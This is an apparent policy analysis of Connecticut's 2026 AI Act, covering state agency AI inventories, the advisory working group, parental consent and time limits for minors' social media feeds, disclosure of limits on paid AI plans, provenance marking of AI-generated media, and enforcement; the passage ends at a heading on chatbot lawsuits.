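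Each inventory entry already had to include the system's name and supplier, what it does, whether it makes or supports decisions, and whether anyone assessed its impact before the state began using it. From the edition due on 31 December 2026, an entry must also give the date of the last impact assessment, whether the system can access personal information, and its known risks to residents, communities and state employees. The department must publish the inventory on the state's open data website. However, it must include these details only "to the extent practicable based on available data", so an entry may list no risks if the agency has never looked for them.

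The state has published at least one earlier inventory, the State of Connecticut's *Executive Branch Artificial Intelligence System Inventory*, which a federal catalogue lists as last modified on 24 December 2024. The State of Connecticut's *Better Outcomes through Holistic Approach and Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports more than 20 AI uses already deployed, with ChatGPT among the tools. The state wrote that document to compete for an award, so its praise for Connecticut's approach is to be expected. The number is also of limited use, because one system that helps decide who receives benefits matters more than 20 that help officials draft emails. The new entries on risks and personal data should make it easier to distinguish between such systems.

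Since 1 October 2026, Section 38 has barred state agencies, and contractors acting for them, from using AI in delivering public assistance unless they follow policies set by the Department of Administrative Services and the Office of Policy and Management, the governor's budget and planning agency. The same condition applies to any function that materially affects people's rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare. Agencies must also follow those policies when buying AI technology. Once an agency has permission to buy a system, it must assess the system's impact and publish the assessment on its website at least 60 days before putting the system into use.

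For example, the Department of Social Services might want software that picks out food aid applications for a fraud check. If the department planned to start using it on 1 March 2027, it would have to publish its assessment by 31 December 2026. A legal aid group could then read the assessment and warn that the software might flag families who move often. The department would not have to reply, because the Act creates no period for public comments. Section 38 also does not require the department to tell a family that software picked out its application.

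Section 38 goes beyond the state's own procedure, at least on paper. It requires an assessment for every AI purchase it covers and makes the results public, with only personal information removed. According to the State of Connecticut's *AI in Connecticut State Government*, the existing procedure requires a full "Responsible Use Assessment" only for higher-risk projects. Agencies submit new or unclear uses of AI for review, and a board of technology, legal, policy, ethics and security experts works with the state's technology bureau.

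The most serious weakness is in the definition of AI technology, which exempts cybersecurity tools, data analytics tools and systems "where artificial intelligence is incidental and not determinative". If those words apply only to systems, every data analytics tool is exempt, and the supplier of the fraud software could easily call it an analytics tool. The better reading is that the words apply to all three, so an analytics tool is exempt only when AI plays a minor part in it. The other reading is hard to reconcile with a rule that mentions public assistance by name, because it would exempt some of the systems that most affect people who depend on benefits.

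The duty to publish an assessment also depends on the agency buying the system. A system built by an agency's own programmers must comply with the state's policies if it affects people's rights or benefits, but section 38 does not require an assessment of it. Systems that agencies were already using in October 2026 are in much the same position. The Act leaves the content of the assessments to the two departments, so their policies will determine how rigorous the assessments are.

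The fiscal note estimates that sections 37 and 38 will cost $514,840 a year. Of this, $314,840 is for two new analysts, and the rest is for computer systems and ongoing bias checks. Two analysts could probably keep a good inventory of a few dozen systems, but they would have much more trouble if agencies began buying AI for most of their work.

### The working group

Section 18 creates a temporary working group to advise the legislature. It must propose legislation on general-purpose AI models, a subject the Senate dropped from SB 2 in 2025, and on requiring social media platforms to signal when they show AI-generated content. It must also recommend who should be liable when an AI agent makes a mistake while acting for a small business, and whether Connecticut should have a special court for technology disputes.

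The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before their release. Proposals limited to that definition would not cover a dangerous model that a company was still testing internally, although section 2 protects employees who speak up in that situation. The group may also propose other AI legislation after reviewing what other states have done, so it can still address the problem.

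The group has 16 voting members. Six must come from the AI industry, related industries, businesses that use AI, or their trade associations, and two must represent small businesses. Business therefore has at least half the votes. Unions have two seats, academics have two, and the governor appoints two members of the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering. The chairs of the General Law Committee can choose anyone for the last two seats. No seat is reserved for consumers, parents or civil liberties groups, so they have a vote only if an appointing official picks someone from among them. The Attorney General and 12 other officials, or their representatives, take part without a vote.

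The Act required the working group to hold its first meeting by 31 August 2026, and it met that week, according to the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Connecticut's AI Working Group Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026). Senator Maroney, Representative Roland Lemar and Vince Wilczynski of the Academy of Science and Engineering lead the group. Members agreed to review the state's AI laws by asking what Connecticut should start, stop and continue doing. The review could cover parts of the 2026 Act, but by then many of the Act's duties will have been in force for only a few months, and its rules on hiring notices and social media will not have taken effect.

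The group must report to the General Law Committee by 1 February 2027 and then disband. Its tasks include advising on a permanent AI council, which could resemble the technology advisory board that the Senate removed from SB 5 in April.

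## What does it change about social media for minors?

From 1 January 2028, a social media platform will need a parent's consent before it shows a personalised feed to a Connecticut user it knows is under 18. In such a feed, software selects other people's posts using information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Section 39 of the Act also restricts late-night notifications and contact with strangers, and requires a daily health warning.

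Section 39 does not mention artificial intelligence. It fits into an AI bill because the big platforms use machine learning to predict which post will keep each user watching, but it is there mainly because Governor Lamont wanted it. In the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), he accused social media companies of creating algorithms that shorten children's attention spans and drive them to addiction. Attorney General Tong had already sued Meta, alleging that it designed Instagram to addict young people, and was investigating TikTok, according to the State of Connecticut's *Governor Lamont, Attorney General Tong Announce Legislation* (2026). To win such a lawsuit, the state has to prove that a company's past conduct was unlawful, whereas Section 39 sets specific rules in advance.

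The rules apply to any website or app that recommends or ranks its users' text, images or video as a significant part of its service. They set no minimum size, so a small hobby forum with a "recommended for you" page could have the same duties as TikTok. They don't cover a film streaming service if its users don't make the films. They also exempt platforms that mainly sell goods, and those that schools use under contract solely for education.

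### Who can have a personalised feed?

Before a platform personalises a user's feed, it must use "commercially reasonable and technically feasible methods" to find out whether the user is under 18. It may personalise the feed for an adult, but for a minor it needs verifiable consent from a parent or guardian. If the check is inconclusive, the platform must presume that the user is an adult, unless it actually knows otherwise.

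NetChoice (2026), a trade group for online businesses, overlooked this presumption in a letter urging Lamont to veto the bill. It wrote that section 39 banned personalised recommendations for anyone a platform cannot confirm to be an adult, which is nearly the opposite of the enacted text.

The presumption matters most for older teenagers. Suppose a platform estimates ages from a video selfie, with an error of up to three years either way. An estimate of 12 is clearly a minor and 30 an adult, but anything between 15 and 21 is inconclusive. A 17-year-old would therefore usually get the feed without a parent's consent.

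It is also unclear what happens when someone refuses the check. The platform could say it tried and could not determine the user's age, but then a 13-year-old could get the feed by refusing. A court might well decide that a check anyone can decline is not a reasonable method. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that California and New York let a state agency write rules on acceptable age checks, but Connecticut's law does not.

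Some kinds of selection need neither an age check nor consent:

- results of a specific search
- posts from accounts, pages or groups that the user follows, or particular posts the user has asked to see
- private messages
- the next item in an existing series by the same person
- selections based on the user's privacy or accessibility settings, or on technical information about the device
- selections based on information that is not persistently tied to the user or device and does not concern the user's past interactions with posts

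A platform could therefore show every teenager the day's most popular videos. But it would need consent to show a girl more videos about dieting because she lingered on earlier ones. It could show her posts from the accounts she follows, and the safest order is newest first. Ranking those posts by what she has watched before would probably need consent, because that uses her past behaviour.

The platform must delete the information it collects for an age check immediately after trying to determine the user's age, and may not use it for anything else. The same rule covers information it collects to get a parent's consent. The only exception is where another law, or another part of this one, makes it necessary to keep or use the information. A platform would presumably delete a photograph of a driving licence but keep a record that the user is an adult, or it would have to repeat the check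 at every visit.

Platforms also may not charge users more or give them a worse service for going without a personalised feed, except where the feed rules make this necessary.

### The default limits

Even with a parent's consent, four limits apply to a minor's account by default:

- The minor can use the personalised feed for at most one hour a day.
- Notifications about recommended posts stop from 9 pm to 8 am.
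- Only users connected to the minor can see or respond to the minor's posts, or exchange messages with the minor.
- The minor cannot see "sensitive content", which means anything the platform considers a breach of its own standards.

The last of these probably adds little, because platforms already remove much of the content that breaks their standards. Under it, a platform with lax standards would also hide less content from children than one with strict standards.

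Platforms must let parents set a different feed limit or different hours for notifications. Parents can also require a private account, although the Future of Privacy Forum notes that this duplicates the default. The governor's office says parents can change or remove all the defaults. The Act is less clear, since it gives parents no specific way to lift the last two defaults and does not expressly forbid teenagers from making their accounts public.

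Platforms must show each user a health warning on the first visit of the day, unless they have reasonably determined that the user is an adult. The warning cites the US Surgeon General as saying that social media may benefit some young people, but that research links it to "significant mental health harms" and has not shown it to be safe for them. Users cannot dismiss the warning, which must fill at least 75% of the screen or window for 30 seconds, or about three hours a year for someone who opens an app every day.

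The presumption of adulthood covers the feed rules but not the warning, so users of uncertain age can get both the feed and the warning. It does not clearly cover the default limits either, which protect anyone who is in fact under 18. A platform that made an honest mistake about a teenager's age could therefore still have broken the law.

### A 14-year-old's day on a video app

Suppose a 14-year-old boy in Bridgeport uses a video app in February 2028. The app's operator knows his age, and his mother has consented to a personalised feed but has not changed the default settings.

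He opens the app at 7.15 am, waits 30 seconds for the warning to clear and watches recommended videos for 20 minutes. The Act does not restrict what time of day he can watch. From 8 am, the app may notify him about recommended videos. After school he watches for another 40 minutes, and then the feed stops because he has used his hour.

The rest of the app still works. He searches for a video on fixing a bicycle and watches new posts from creators he follows. A stranger who liked one of his comments tries to message him but cannot because the two are not connected.

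By 8.30 pm he has spent a total of three hours on the app. The warning returns, this time on at least 25% of the screen for ten seconds, and he can close it early. It returns after every further hour. At 9 pm the notifications about recommended videos stop, but his phone can still buzz when a friend sends a private message. The Act's ban is narrower than the governor's summary of the law, which suggests that all notifications are banned at night.

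The one-hour limit matters only to families that consent to a personalised feed, because a minor whose parent refuses consent doesn't get one. The limit applies to each platform separately, so a minor with a parent's consent on three apps could watch three hours of recommended videos a day.

### What will the public learn?

Each year, platforms must publish how many Connecticut users they had and what share of them had parental consent and the default settings. They must also publish the average daily time users spent on the platform, broken down by age and hour of the day.

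The first disclosure is due by 1 March 2028 and covers 2027, before the other rules apply. Its consent figures will probably be close to zero, but its figures on time spent will provide a baseline. If 14-year-olds average two hours a day in 2027 and still do in 2028, the limits have probably had little effect on total use. A fall would be harder to interpret because some teenagers might have started claiming to be adults.

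### Would the rules improve mental health?

The best experiments on giving up social media, mostly conducted with adults, have found small average benefits. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues studied more than 35,000 people before the 2020 US election. People who stayed off Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.06 standard deviations on an index of happiness, anxiety and depression, compared with people who left for only one week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.04. The Facebook effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram benefit seemed to come mainly from women under 25, which is some reason to expect larger benefits from rules aimed at young people.

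Researchers disagree about how to interpret the smaller experiments. Ferguson (2024) combined 27 of them and found an average benefit of about 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who argue that social media has harmed a generation, objected that he had mixed breaks of a few days, during which heavy users may feel worse, with longer breaks, which showed more benefit.

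Studies that follow children over time also conflict. Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children from age 9 or 10 and found that those who increased their social media use tended to have slightly more depressive symptoms a year later. A University of Manchester team followed about 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years and found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression the next year. Neither study can rule out other causes as well as an experiment could.

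Connecticut's rules still let minors use social media, so experiments that limit its use are more relevant than experiments that stop it. Davis and Goldfield (2024) studied 220 emotionally distressed students aged 17 to 25 and asked some of them to limit social media on their phones to an hour a day for three weeks. Those students reported less depression and anxiety than students who had no limit. But the participants knew which group they were in, and their limit covered all social media, whereas Connecticut's covers one type of feed on one platform at a time.

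There is good evidence that personalised feeds keep people online. Guess and colleagues (2023) switched some adult Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feeds to chronological ones, and those users spent much less time on the platforms. The study measured political attitudes, not mental health, so it supports only the first step of Connecticut's argument.

A trial in Bradford, England, should help more. Researchers announced in January 2026 that it would involve about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15. An app would limit some of them to an hour of social media a day and block their access overnight. Results are due in 2027, in time for Connecticut's legislature to adjust the rules before they take effect.

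The evidence for warnings is the weakest. When Surgeon General Vivek Murthy called for warning labels in 2024, he cited tobacco labels and a survey in which 76% of Latino parents said a warning would make them limit or monitor their children's use. Parents' predictions about their own behavior are a poor guide to how a 14-year-old will respond to a warning after seeing it many times.

On this evidence, the feed and time limits might help some teenagers a little but are unlikely to bring a large improvement across the state. The case for the limits on strangers and night-time notifications rests on safety and sleep, not on whether feeds cause depression.

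### Will the courts allow it?

Section 39 is most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the state to show that no less restrictive rule would work. A content-neutral law faces the easier "intermediate scrutiny", which requires it to serve an important aim without burdening much more speech than necessary. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) shows that courts have often disagreed about which test applies to social media laws.

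The table gives the position in early December 2026 of the cases closest to Connecticut's rules.

| State and rule | Position | Part of section 39 most affected |
|---|---|---|
| California: parental consent for personalised feeds | Judge refused to block it in August; appeal pending | Feed rules |
| Virginia: one hour a day for under-16s | Blocked since February; appeal court heard argument in October | One-hour limit |
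| Colorado: health warnings for minors | Blocked since November 2025 | Health warning |
| New York: parental consent for personalised feeds and overnight notifications | Lawsuit filed in November; rules due to start on 25 January 2027 | Feed and notification rules |
| New York: health warnings | Lawsuit filed in November | Health warning |

In California, Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that choosing what to put in a feed is a form of speech. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that platforms' decisions about which posts to carry are protected expression. Judge Edward Davila disagreed. He accepted that removing posts about self-harm expresses a value judgement, but considered a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of the user's interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A platform shows someone cat videos because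 it predicts that the person will watch them, not to express a view about cats.

This reasoning would protect Connecticut's feed rules, but it is open to challenge. A company chooses what its software favors, and can set it to demote gossip or promote news. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal judge in Florida has held that the First Amendment applies when a platform combines human judgement with algorithms.

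The mirror argument also does not answer a claim based on teenagers' own rights. *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) describes a brief to the appeals court in which the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other organisations argue that California's law stops young people from using recommendations to see what others have posted. Connecticut could reply that teenagers can still find the same posts by searching or following accounts. That is a fair answer for those who know what to look for, but less so for a lonely 15-year-old who doesn't yet know that a community of people like him exists.

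An earlier ruling in a California case is more encouraging for Connecticut. In 2025, the federal appeals court for the western states found that California could probably require platforms to make minors' accounts private by default, but probably could not require them to hide the number of "likes" on a post. Connecticut's law has a similar privacy rule and does not require platforms to hide like counts.

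Virginia's one-hour limit covers the whole platform, so a 15-year-old who has used the hour cannot even search. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny because the law exempted sites for news, sports, entertainment and shopping, and so treated some subjects better than others. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026) reported that a divided appeals court refused in August to let the state enforce the limit during the appeal. At the October hearing, one judge said the law had a "big brother atmosphere", according to Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*.

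Connecticut's limit is easier to defend than Virginia's because it leaves the rest of the platform open and has fewer exemptions. California has a similar one-hour default for feeds, and Stanciuc lists it among the provisions that Judge Davila declined to block. But Connecticut's exemption for platforms that sell goods resembles one of Virginia's, and its limit also covers 16- and 17-year-olds, which Virginia's did not.

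The health warning is the part of section 39 that courts are most likely to block. States have leeway to require disclosures only of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's own products. The judge who blocked Colorado's warnings about social media and young people's health decided that they were opinions on a disputed subject, and that the state could have given minors the information itself. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) reported the injunction, and Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* describes it as still in place a year later. A challenge to a similar law in Minnesota is also before a federal court.

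Connecticut's best argument is that its warning reports a fact, because the Surgeon General did issue such a warning. But the research is disputed, and Connecticut's warning lacks the qualification in New York's, which says only that "excessive use may be associated with" harm. Its size is also a problem. In its veto letter, NetChoice cites a 2019 decision against a San Francisco health warning that would have covered 20% of each advert for sugary drinks. Connecticut's covers at least 75% of the screen, and users can't skip it. A smaller warning that users could close would be easier to defend and might work just as well.

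Appeals courts have recently been more favorable to age checks and parental consent. In October 2026, the appeals court covering Florida and Georgia let Florida enforce its limits on children's accounts, as Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban* reported, and let Georgia enforce its age-check law. NetChoice's May letter cited a permanent injunction against Ohio's parental consent law as a sign of what Connecticut could expect, but the Congressional Research Service reports that another appeals court has since rejected that challenge. Connecticut's presumption of adulthood should also help the law in court, because it makes adults less likely to lose access to lawful posts for not proving their age.

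None of these rulings binds the federal courts in Connecticut. Those courts belong to the same appeals circuit as the ones in New York and Vermont, so the New York cases matter most. NetChoice has asked a judge to block New York's feed rules before they take effect (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026). It has also sued Vermont over its law on children's online safety (Dickerson, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*, 2026). An appeals decision on New York's feed rules would largely settle whether Connecticut can enforce its own.

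No public report of a lawsuit against section 39 had appeared by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the industry accepts it, since NetChoice sued over New York's feed rules only about two months before they were due to start. On the same timetable, a suit against Connecticut would come in autumn 2027.

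## What does it require of paid AI services and AI-generated media?

Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has required companies that run the most popular AI image, audio and video generators to tell consumers in the state the limits of a paid plan before charging them for it. The companies must also attach data to what their systems produce so that people can find out where it came from.

The media rule is in section 15 of the Act. The subscription rule was in section 1, which never took effect. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, HB 5222, which also replaced the Act's verification pilot, repealed that section and substituted a narrower rule. LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026) records that the House passed HB 5222 on 5 May, four days after passing SB 5, and that Lamont signed it on 2 June. Published guides can mislead on this point, since Davis Polk gives the repealed definition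 of a provider, and Wiggin and Dana's *2026 Legislative Session* (2026) lists the old and new rules side by side as if both applied.

### Which subscriptions does the rule cover?

Section 1 would have covered any paid subscription to a product that "uses or incorporates" AI, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) read it that broadly. The Act's definition of AI includes systems that only make predictions or recommendations, so the section would have covered a film streaming service that suggests what to watch, and probably a paid email account with a modern spam filter. The section set no minimum business size, so a yoga app that used AI and had 300 customers would have needed written acceptance from each customer before charging $5.

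The replacement covers a company only if it makes a generative AI system with more than one million monthly users worldwide, opens it to the public for personal use and sells it by subscription. The rule no longer covers the streaming service or the yoga app unless they also run a generative AI system of that size.

It is less clear whether the rule covers a chatbot that writes only text. The new law defines generative AI as technology that uses machine learning "to generate images, audio or video", which seems to exclude text-only chatbots. But the definition also includes "any system" that uses deep learning or natural language processing, and the disclosure rule mentions limits on tokens, the units in which companies measure text. The state could therefore argue that the legislature meant to cover all chatbots. The better reading is that the second part of the definition only lists techniques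 for making images, audio or video, because otherwise the definition would also cover spam filters. The question matters less for the big assistants that also generate images or audio.

The rule protects Connecticut residents who use the service for themselves. Someone who buys the same plan to make pictures for her employer's ads is not a consumer under this law. A provider usually can't tell the two apart at checkout, so the simplest course is to show everyone the notice.

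### What must the customer see and accept?

Before the first payment, the provider must give a written notice with enough information for a reasonable consumer to decide whether to buy. The notice must describe any limits on quantity or quality that the provider may impose, including in response to the customer's conduct. It must also disclose whether the provider can choose to cut off access, remove functions or make them worse.

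Limits on quantity or quality include a cap on images per day and moving customers to a weaker model at busy times. BCLP's description of the original section also included "accuracy limitations", but that reading is hard to support because a chatbot's tendency to make mistakes is not something the provider imposes under the contract.

The customer must then accept the terms in writing. The law prescribes no particular screen, button or wording, according to Subscription Insider's *Connecticut Requires Written Acceptance for Certain AI Subscription Renewals* (2026). A checkbox beside a short list of limits would probably be enough. A link to 40 pages of general terms would be riskier, since few reasonable consumers could find the limits there.

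At renewal, the notice must cover limits and powers that are new or have changed since the last term. The table uses a hypothetical annual plan for a chatbot that also makes images as an example.

| Date | What the provider does | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2026 | Sells the plan with a cap of 200 messages a day | Disclose the cap and any power to lower it, and get written acceptance before charging |
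| 1 March 2027 | Lowers the cap to 120 | No new notice, provided that the first one disclosed the power to do this |
| 15 October 2027 | Renews the plan with a cap of 80 | Disclose the new cap and get written acceptance before charging again |

The customer loses 40% of her messages in March, and this rule gives her no remedy, such as a refund or a right to cancel. If the provider had not disclosed in the first notice that it could lower the cap, it would have broken the law when it sold her the plan.

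The case is harder if the cap stays at 120 when the plan renews, because the provider could argue that nothing has changed. But the customer has only ever accepted a cap of 200, and a court should probably compare the renewal terms with that. On a monthly plan, she would learn of the March cut within a month, so people who pay for a year in advance get the least protection.

Requiring written acceptance at renewal could have a larger effect than requiring notice. Most subscriptions continue until the customer objects, but here, if a limit changes and the customer ignores the notice, the provider cannot take the next payment. Some people will lose a service they wanted, and others will stop paying for one they had forgotten. If nothing has changed, the provider can argue that the original acceptance still stands, although the law does not make this explicit. Inside Privacy (2026) notes that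 the rule does not appear to be limited to plans that renew automatically.

### Would clearer terms help?

AI plans have unusually unstable terms, which PYMNTS's *Connecticut Makes AI’s Fine Print a Consumer Protection Issue* (2026) attributes to new models, changes in computing capacity and frequent repricing. Such terms can lead to disputes like Karl Kahn's lawsuit against Anthropic. According to PYMNTS's *Connecticut Requires AI Companies to Disclose Subscription Limits* (2026), Kahn alleges that subscribers to the company's Claude Max plans could not easily work out their limits, and that Anthropic changed those limits without properly telling them. The $100-a-month plan offered five times as much use as the basic paid plan, and the $200-a-month plan offered 20 times as much.

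Kahn says one five-hour session on the larger plan used 15% of his weekly allowance. At that rate, the allowance would last fewer than seven sessions, or about 33 hours a week. A buyer could not work that out from "20 times". Connecticut's rule would not have protected Kahn, who lives in Washington, D.C., but it would require covered providers to disclose weekly caps as well as five-hour ones.

A weakness of the rule is that a provider can state that it may change any limit at any time, and then do so. The customer learns that limits can change but not how the provider is likely to change them. A notice with only that statement might fail the "reasonable consumer" test if the provider already had a fixed cap and left it out. A provider whose limits vary with demand has a better excuse for being vague.

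Outsiders cannot easily tell how far providers have changed their terms for Connecticut, because providers can put the notice in the checkout process without rewriting their public terms and do not have to file it with the state. The Attorney General can ask for the notice, or a customer can keep a copy.

### Which pictures and recordings need provenance data?

Section 15 also applies to makers of generators with more than one million monthly users. When such a system creates or "materially alters" an image, video or audio, its maker must, as far as is commercially and technically reasonable, include provenance data that lets a consumer assess whether the content came from that maker's system. The maker must also use reasonable methods to make the data hard to remove or tamper with.

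Minor brightness changes, resizing, cropping and filters do not count as material if they leave the meaning much the same. An AI editor does not have to add the required information if it only brightens a photograph of a street protest, but it does if it puts a gun in a protester's hand. Cropping could also be material, because cutting a gun out of the photograph changes the meaning as much as adding one.

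The rule exempts sales between businesses, services that only provide video games or interactive experiences, and tools used solely to enlarge, compress or clean up a file. The data does not have to identify the person who made the picture, so someone can publish an AI cartoon of the governor anonymously, although the file should show that AI generated it.

When a popular app runs on another company's model, the law might cover neither company. The app's owner could argue that it did not create the generator, and the model's supplier could argue that it sells only to businesses. The owner's argument is weaker, because the law defines a generator as a "technology" and the covered company as anyone who "creates, codes or otherwise produces" it. A company that turns a licensed model into an image-making app arguably fits those words.

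### How does signed metadata work?

The Act names one technical standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Consumers may know its labels as "Content Credentials". If a man in New Haven asks a generator for a picture of his street under water, the process is roughly this:

1. The generator makes the picture and writes a set of statements about it, for example that an AI model created it and which company's software was used.
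2. It calculates a "hash" of the picture, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the picture.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret digital key that only the company holds. It stores the result in the file, with a certificate that identifies the company.
4. A program that opens the file uses the certificate to check the signature, and checks that it trusts whoever issued the certificate. It then calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the picture since the company signed it.
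5. If the man edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new signed record that refers to the first one. The file then carries its own history.

The signature proves who made the statements and that they have not been altered, but it would still be valid if the company had signed false statements.

The method exposes forgery well but does little to stop someone from removing the record. Altering the record breaks its signature, but a screenshot creates a new file with no record. A checking program can't distinguish that file from a photograph taken with a camera that never supported the standard, so missing data is not evidence that a picture is real.

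A watermark is a pattern of tiny changes that the generator makes to the pixels or sound. People don't notice the pattern, but a detector can find it. Google's SynthID is a well-known example. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it often survives a screenshot or compression, though heavy editing can destroy it. A watermark holds much less information than a signed record, and the detector gives a probability instead of a definite answer. Often only the company that made the watermark can read it.

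The two methods can support each other, because a watermark can carry an identification number that a checking program uses to look up a signed record after somebody has stripped it from the file. The Act's definition of provenance data covers both methods, since it includes data "embedded into digital content" as well as metadata. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026) uses too narrow a heading, "Embedded metadata", for its summary of section 15.

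### What happens when someone uploads the file?

Social media platforms usually compress and re-save what people upload, which can delete the signed record. Section 15 binds only the makers of generators, so it does not prohibit this. If the man in New Haven posts his flood picture and the platform strips the record, his neighbours see what looks like an ordinary photograph of their street.

Tests from 2025 suggest that this was common. That October, the Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with Content Credentials attached, to eight large platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was not real, and it put the notice in the video's description. The same month, Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that several platforms had correctly labelled about 30% of the 516 AI-generated posts it had placed on them. That figure doesn't measure how much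 of the data survived, because a platform can read the data and still fail to show viewers a label.

Many AI image generators also lacked adequate machine-readable marking. In 2025, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig of Maastricht University examined 50 widely used systems and found it in only 38%. The largest companies did better, and OpenAI, Adobe and Google were all attaching signed metadata to at least some of their images before Connecticut's rule began. All these tests predate the rule, so they provide a baseline for judging it but don't measure compliance.

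### How does California's law compare?

The Future of Privacy Forum credits California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, with starting the trend of provenance laws that Connecticut joined. Utah and Washington also have such laws. A 2025 amendment to California's act moved the start of its duties for AI generators to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from January 2027.

| | Connecticut (section 15) | California (as amended in 2025) |
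|---|---|---|
| Generators covered | Over one million monthly users | Over one million monthly users |
| Hidden data in images, audio and video | Yes, with no fixed contents | Yes, including the provider's name, the system's version, and the time |
| Visible or audible label | No | The provider must offer users the option |
| Free detection tool | No | Yes |
| Companies that license the generator | No specific duty | Contracts must require them to keep the hidden marking |
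| Platforms | No duty | Large ones must look for standard provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it |

A woman in California who receives a suspicious recording can upload it to a provider's detection tool to check whether that provider's system made it. She may have to try each company's tool, and negative results from all of them still don't show that the recording is genuine. The visible label is less useful against deception because the user decides whether to add it, and a fraudster won't.

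Connecticut residents will probably benefit from California's law anyway. A company is unlikely to build a generator that marks pictures for only one state, and a platform that stops stripping data for Californians may find it easiest to stop for everyone. Section 15 also lets Connecticut's own Attorney General act if a generator's maker does not mark its content.

### What is "commercially and technically reasonable"?

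Attaching signed metadata to pictures is hard to call unreasonable, because the standard is public, free software can apply it, and several of the biggest companies already use it. A company whose generator has more than a million users a month would struggle to show that it could not afford a certificate and some engineering time.

The duty to make the data difficult to remove is more demanding. Signed metadata alone does not really meet it, since anyone can remove the metadata by taking a screenshot. The Act's reference to the C2PA standard may mean that following the standard is enough, or only that it is one of the methods a provider should use. The words "including, but not limited to" favour the second reading. If so, a large provider may also need a watermark, at least for images, where rivals have shown that watermarking works at scale. What counts as reasonable would then become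 stricter as the technology improved, without any change in the law.

Leniency is easier to justify for live audio. When an AI voice speaks over the telephone, the listener receives no file that could carry metadata, and the telephone network may damage a watermark, so a provider could reasonably do less to mark the audio.

Section 15 requires that a consumer be able to assess the content, which the consumer cannot do if a company uses only a secret watermark and keeps the detector to itself. The section does not expressly require a public detector, but a provider that relies on a watermark alone probably has to offer one. Signed metadata presents less of a problem because anyone can check it with a free program.

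Even strict enforcement would miss the people most determined to deceive, who can download an open image model, run it on a home computer and switch off any marking. The rule should work better in the far more common case where someone makes a picture with a popular app and others share it without knowing its origin, provided the picture still carries the data when it reaches them.

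## Who enforces the law, and could the federal government override it?

For most of the Act's rules, only Connecticut's Attorney General, William Tong, can sue a company. People who suspect discrimination in hiring can bring their own complaints. From 2028, people who lose money because a social media platform breaks the rules on feeds will probably be able to sue it. Parents almost certainly cannot sue under the chatbot rules, although some press reports said they could. A federal law could override much of the Act, but an executive order cannot.

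### Who can act on each part?

The table follows the text that the Connecticut General Assembly enacted.

| Part (sections) | Who can act | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who report dangers (2) | Attorney General | A fine of up to $1,000 per violation; court orders |
| Companion chatbots, all users (5) | Attorney General only | Fines and court orders for an unfair trade practice |
| Companion chatbots, minors (6) | Attorney General only, though the wording is less complete | The same |
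| Hiring notices (8–11) | Attorney General only | The same |
| Discrimination through software (13–14) | The person affected | A job, lost pay, damages |
| Provenance data (15) | Attorney General only | The same as for chatbots |
| Layoff disclosure (26) | Nobody named | No penalty |
| State agencies' use of AI (37–38) | Nobody named | No penalty |
| Social media and minors (39) | Attorney General, Commissioner of Consumer Protection, and probably anyone who loses money | Fines, court orders and damages |

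The original rule on AI subscriptions also left enforcement to the Attorney General alone, before Public Act 26-100 replaced it.

Under the Unfair Trade Practices Act, the Commissioner of Consumer Protection can order investigations and issue subpoenas, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Chapter 735a Unfair Trade Practices* (2026). The sections on chatbots, hiring notices and provenance data exclude the commissioner by reserving enforcement "solely" to the Attorney General. The commissioner appears only in the last row because Section 39 does not include that restriction.

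### What can a court order?

If a company commits an unfair trade practice, the Attorney General can ask the state's Superior Court to order it to stop and to pay back money that people lost. The court can also fine the company up to $5,000 for each wilful violation. A company can act wilfully without knowing that its conduct was a violation, because the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 42-110o. Civil penalties*, requires only that it "knew or should have known".

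A company that disobeys a court order risks a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Justia's *Section 42-110o* (2023). The state's 2026 supplement to the chapter does not change these amounts. The $5,000 goes to the state, although USLegal describes it as money that an injured person can recover.

As under section 2, a court would have to decide how to count violations, and the count matters more than the amount. Suppose the Hartford insurer with 400 applicants sends none of them a notice about its ranking software in 2028. If a court counted each applicant separately, the maximum fine would be:

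400 × $5,000 = $2 million

A judge could treat a single faulty application page as one violation, or set a much lower fine. Still, an AI developer with billions in revenue risks $1,000 for adopting a policy of punishing whistleblowers (see section 2), a fifth of what an employer risks for one missing notice.

Many cases will probably end without a trial. The older statute lets a business sign an "assurance of voluntary compliance", promising to change its conduct. If it breaks the promise, the law treats the breach as wilful, so the state no longer has to show what the company knew.

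### Can parents sue over a chatbot?

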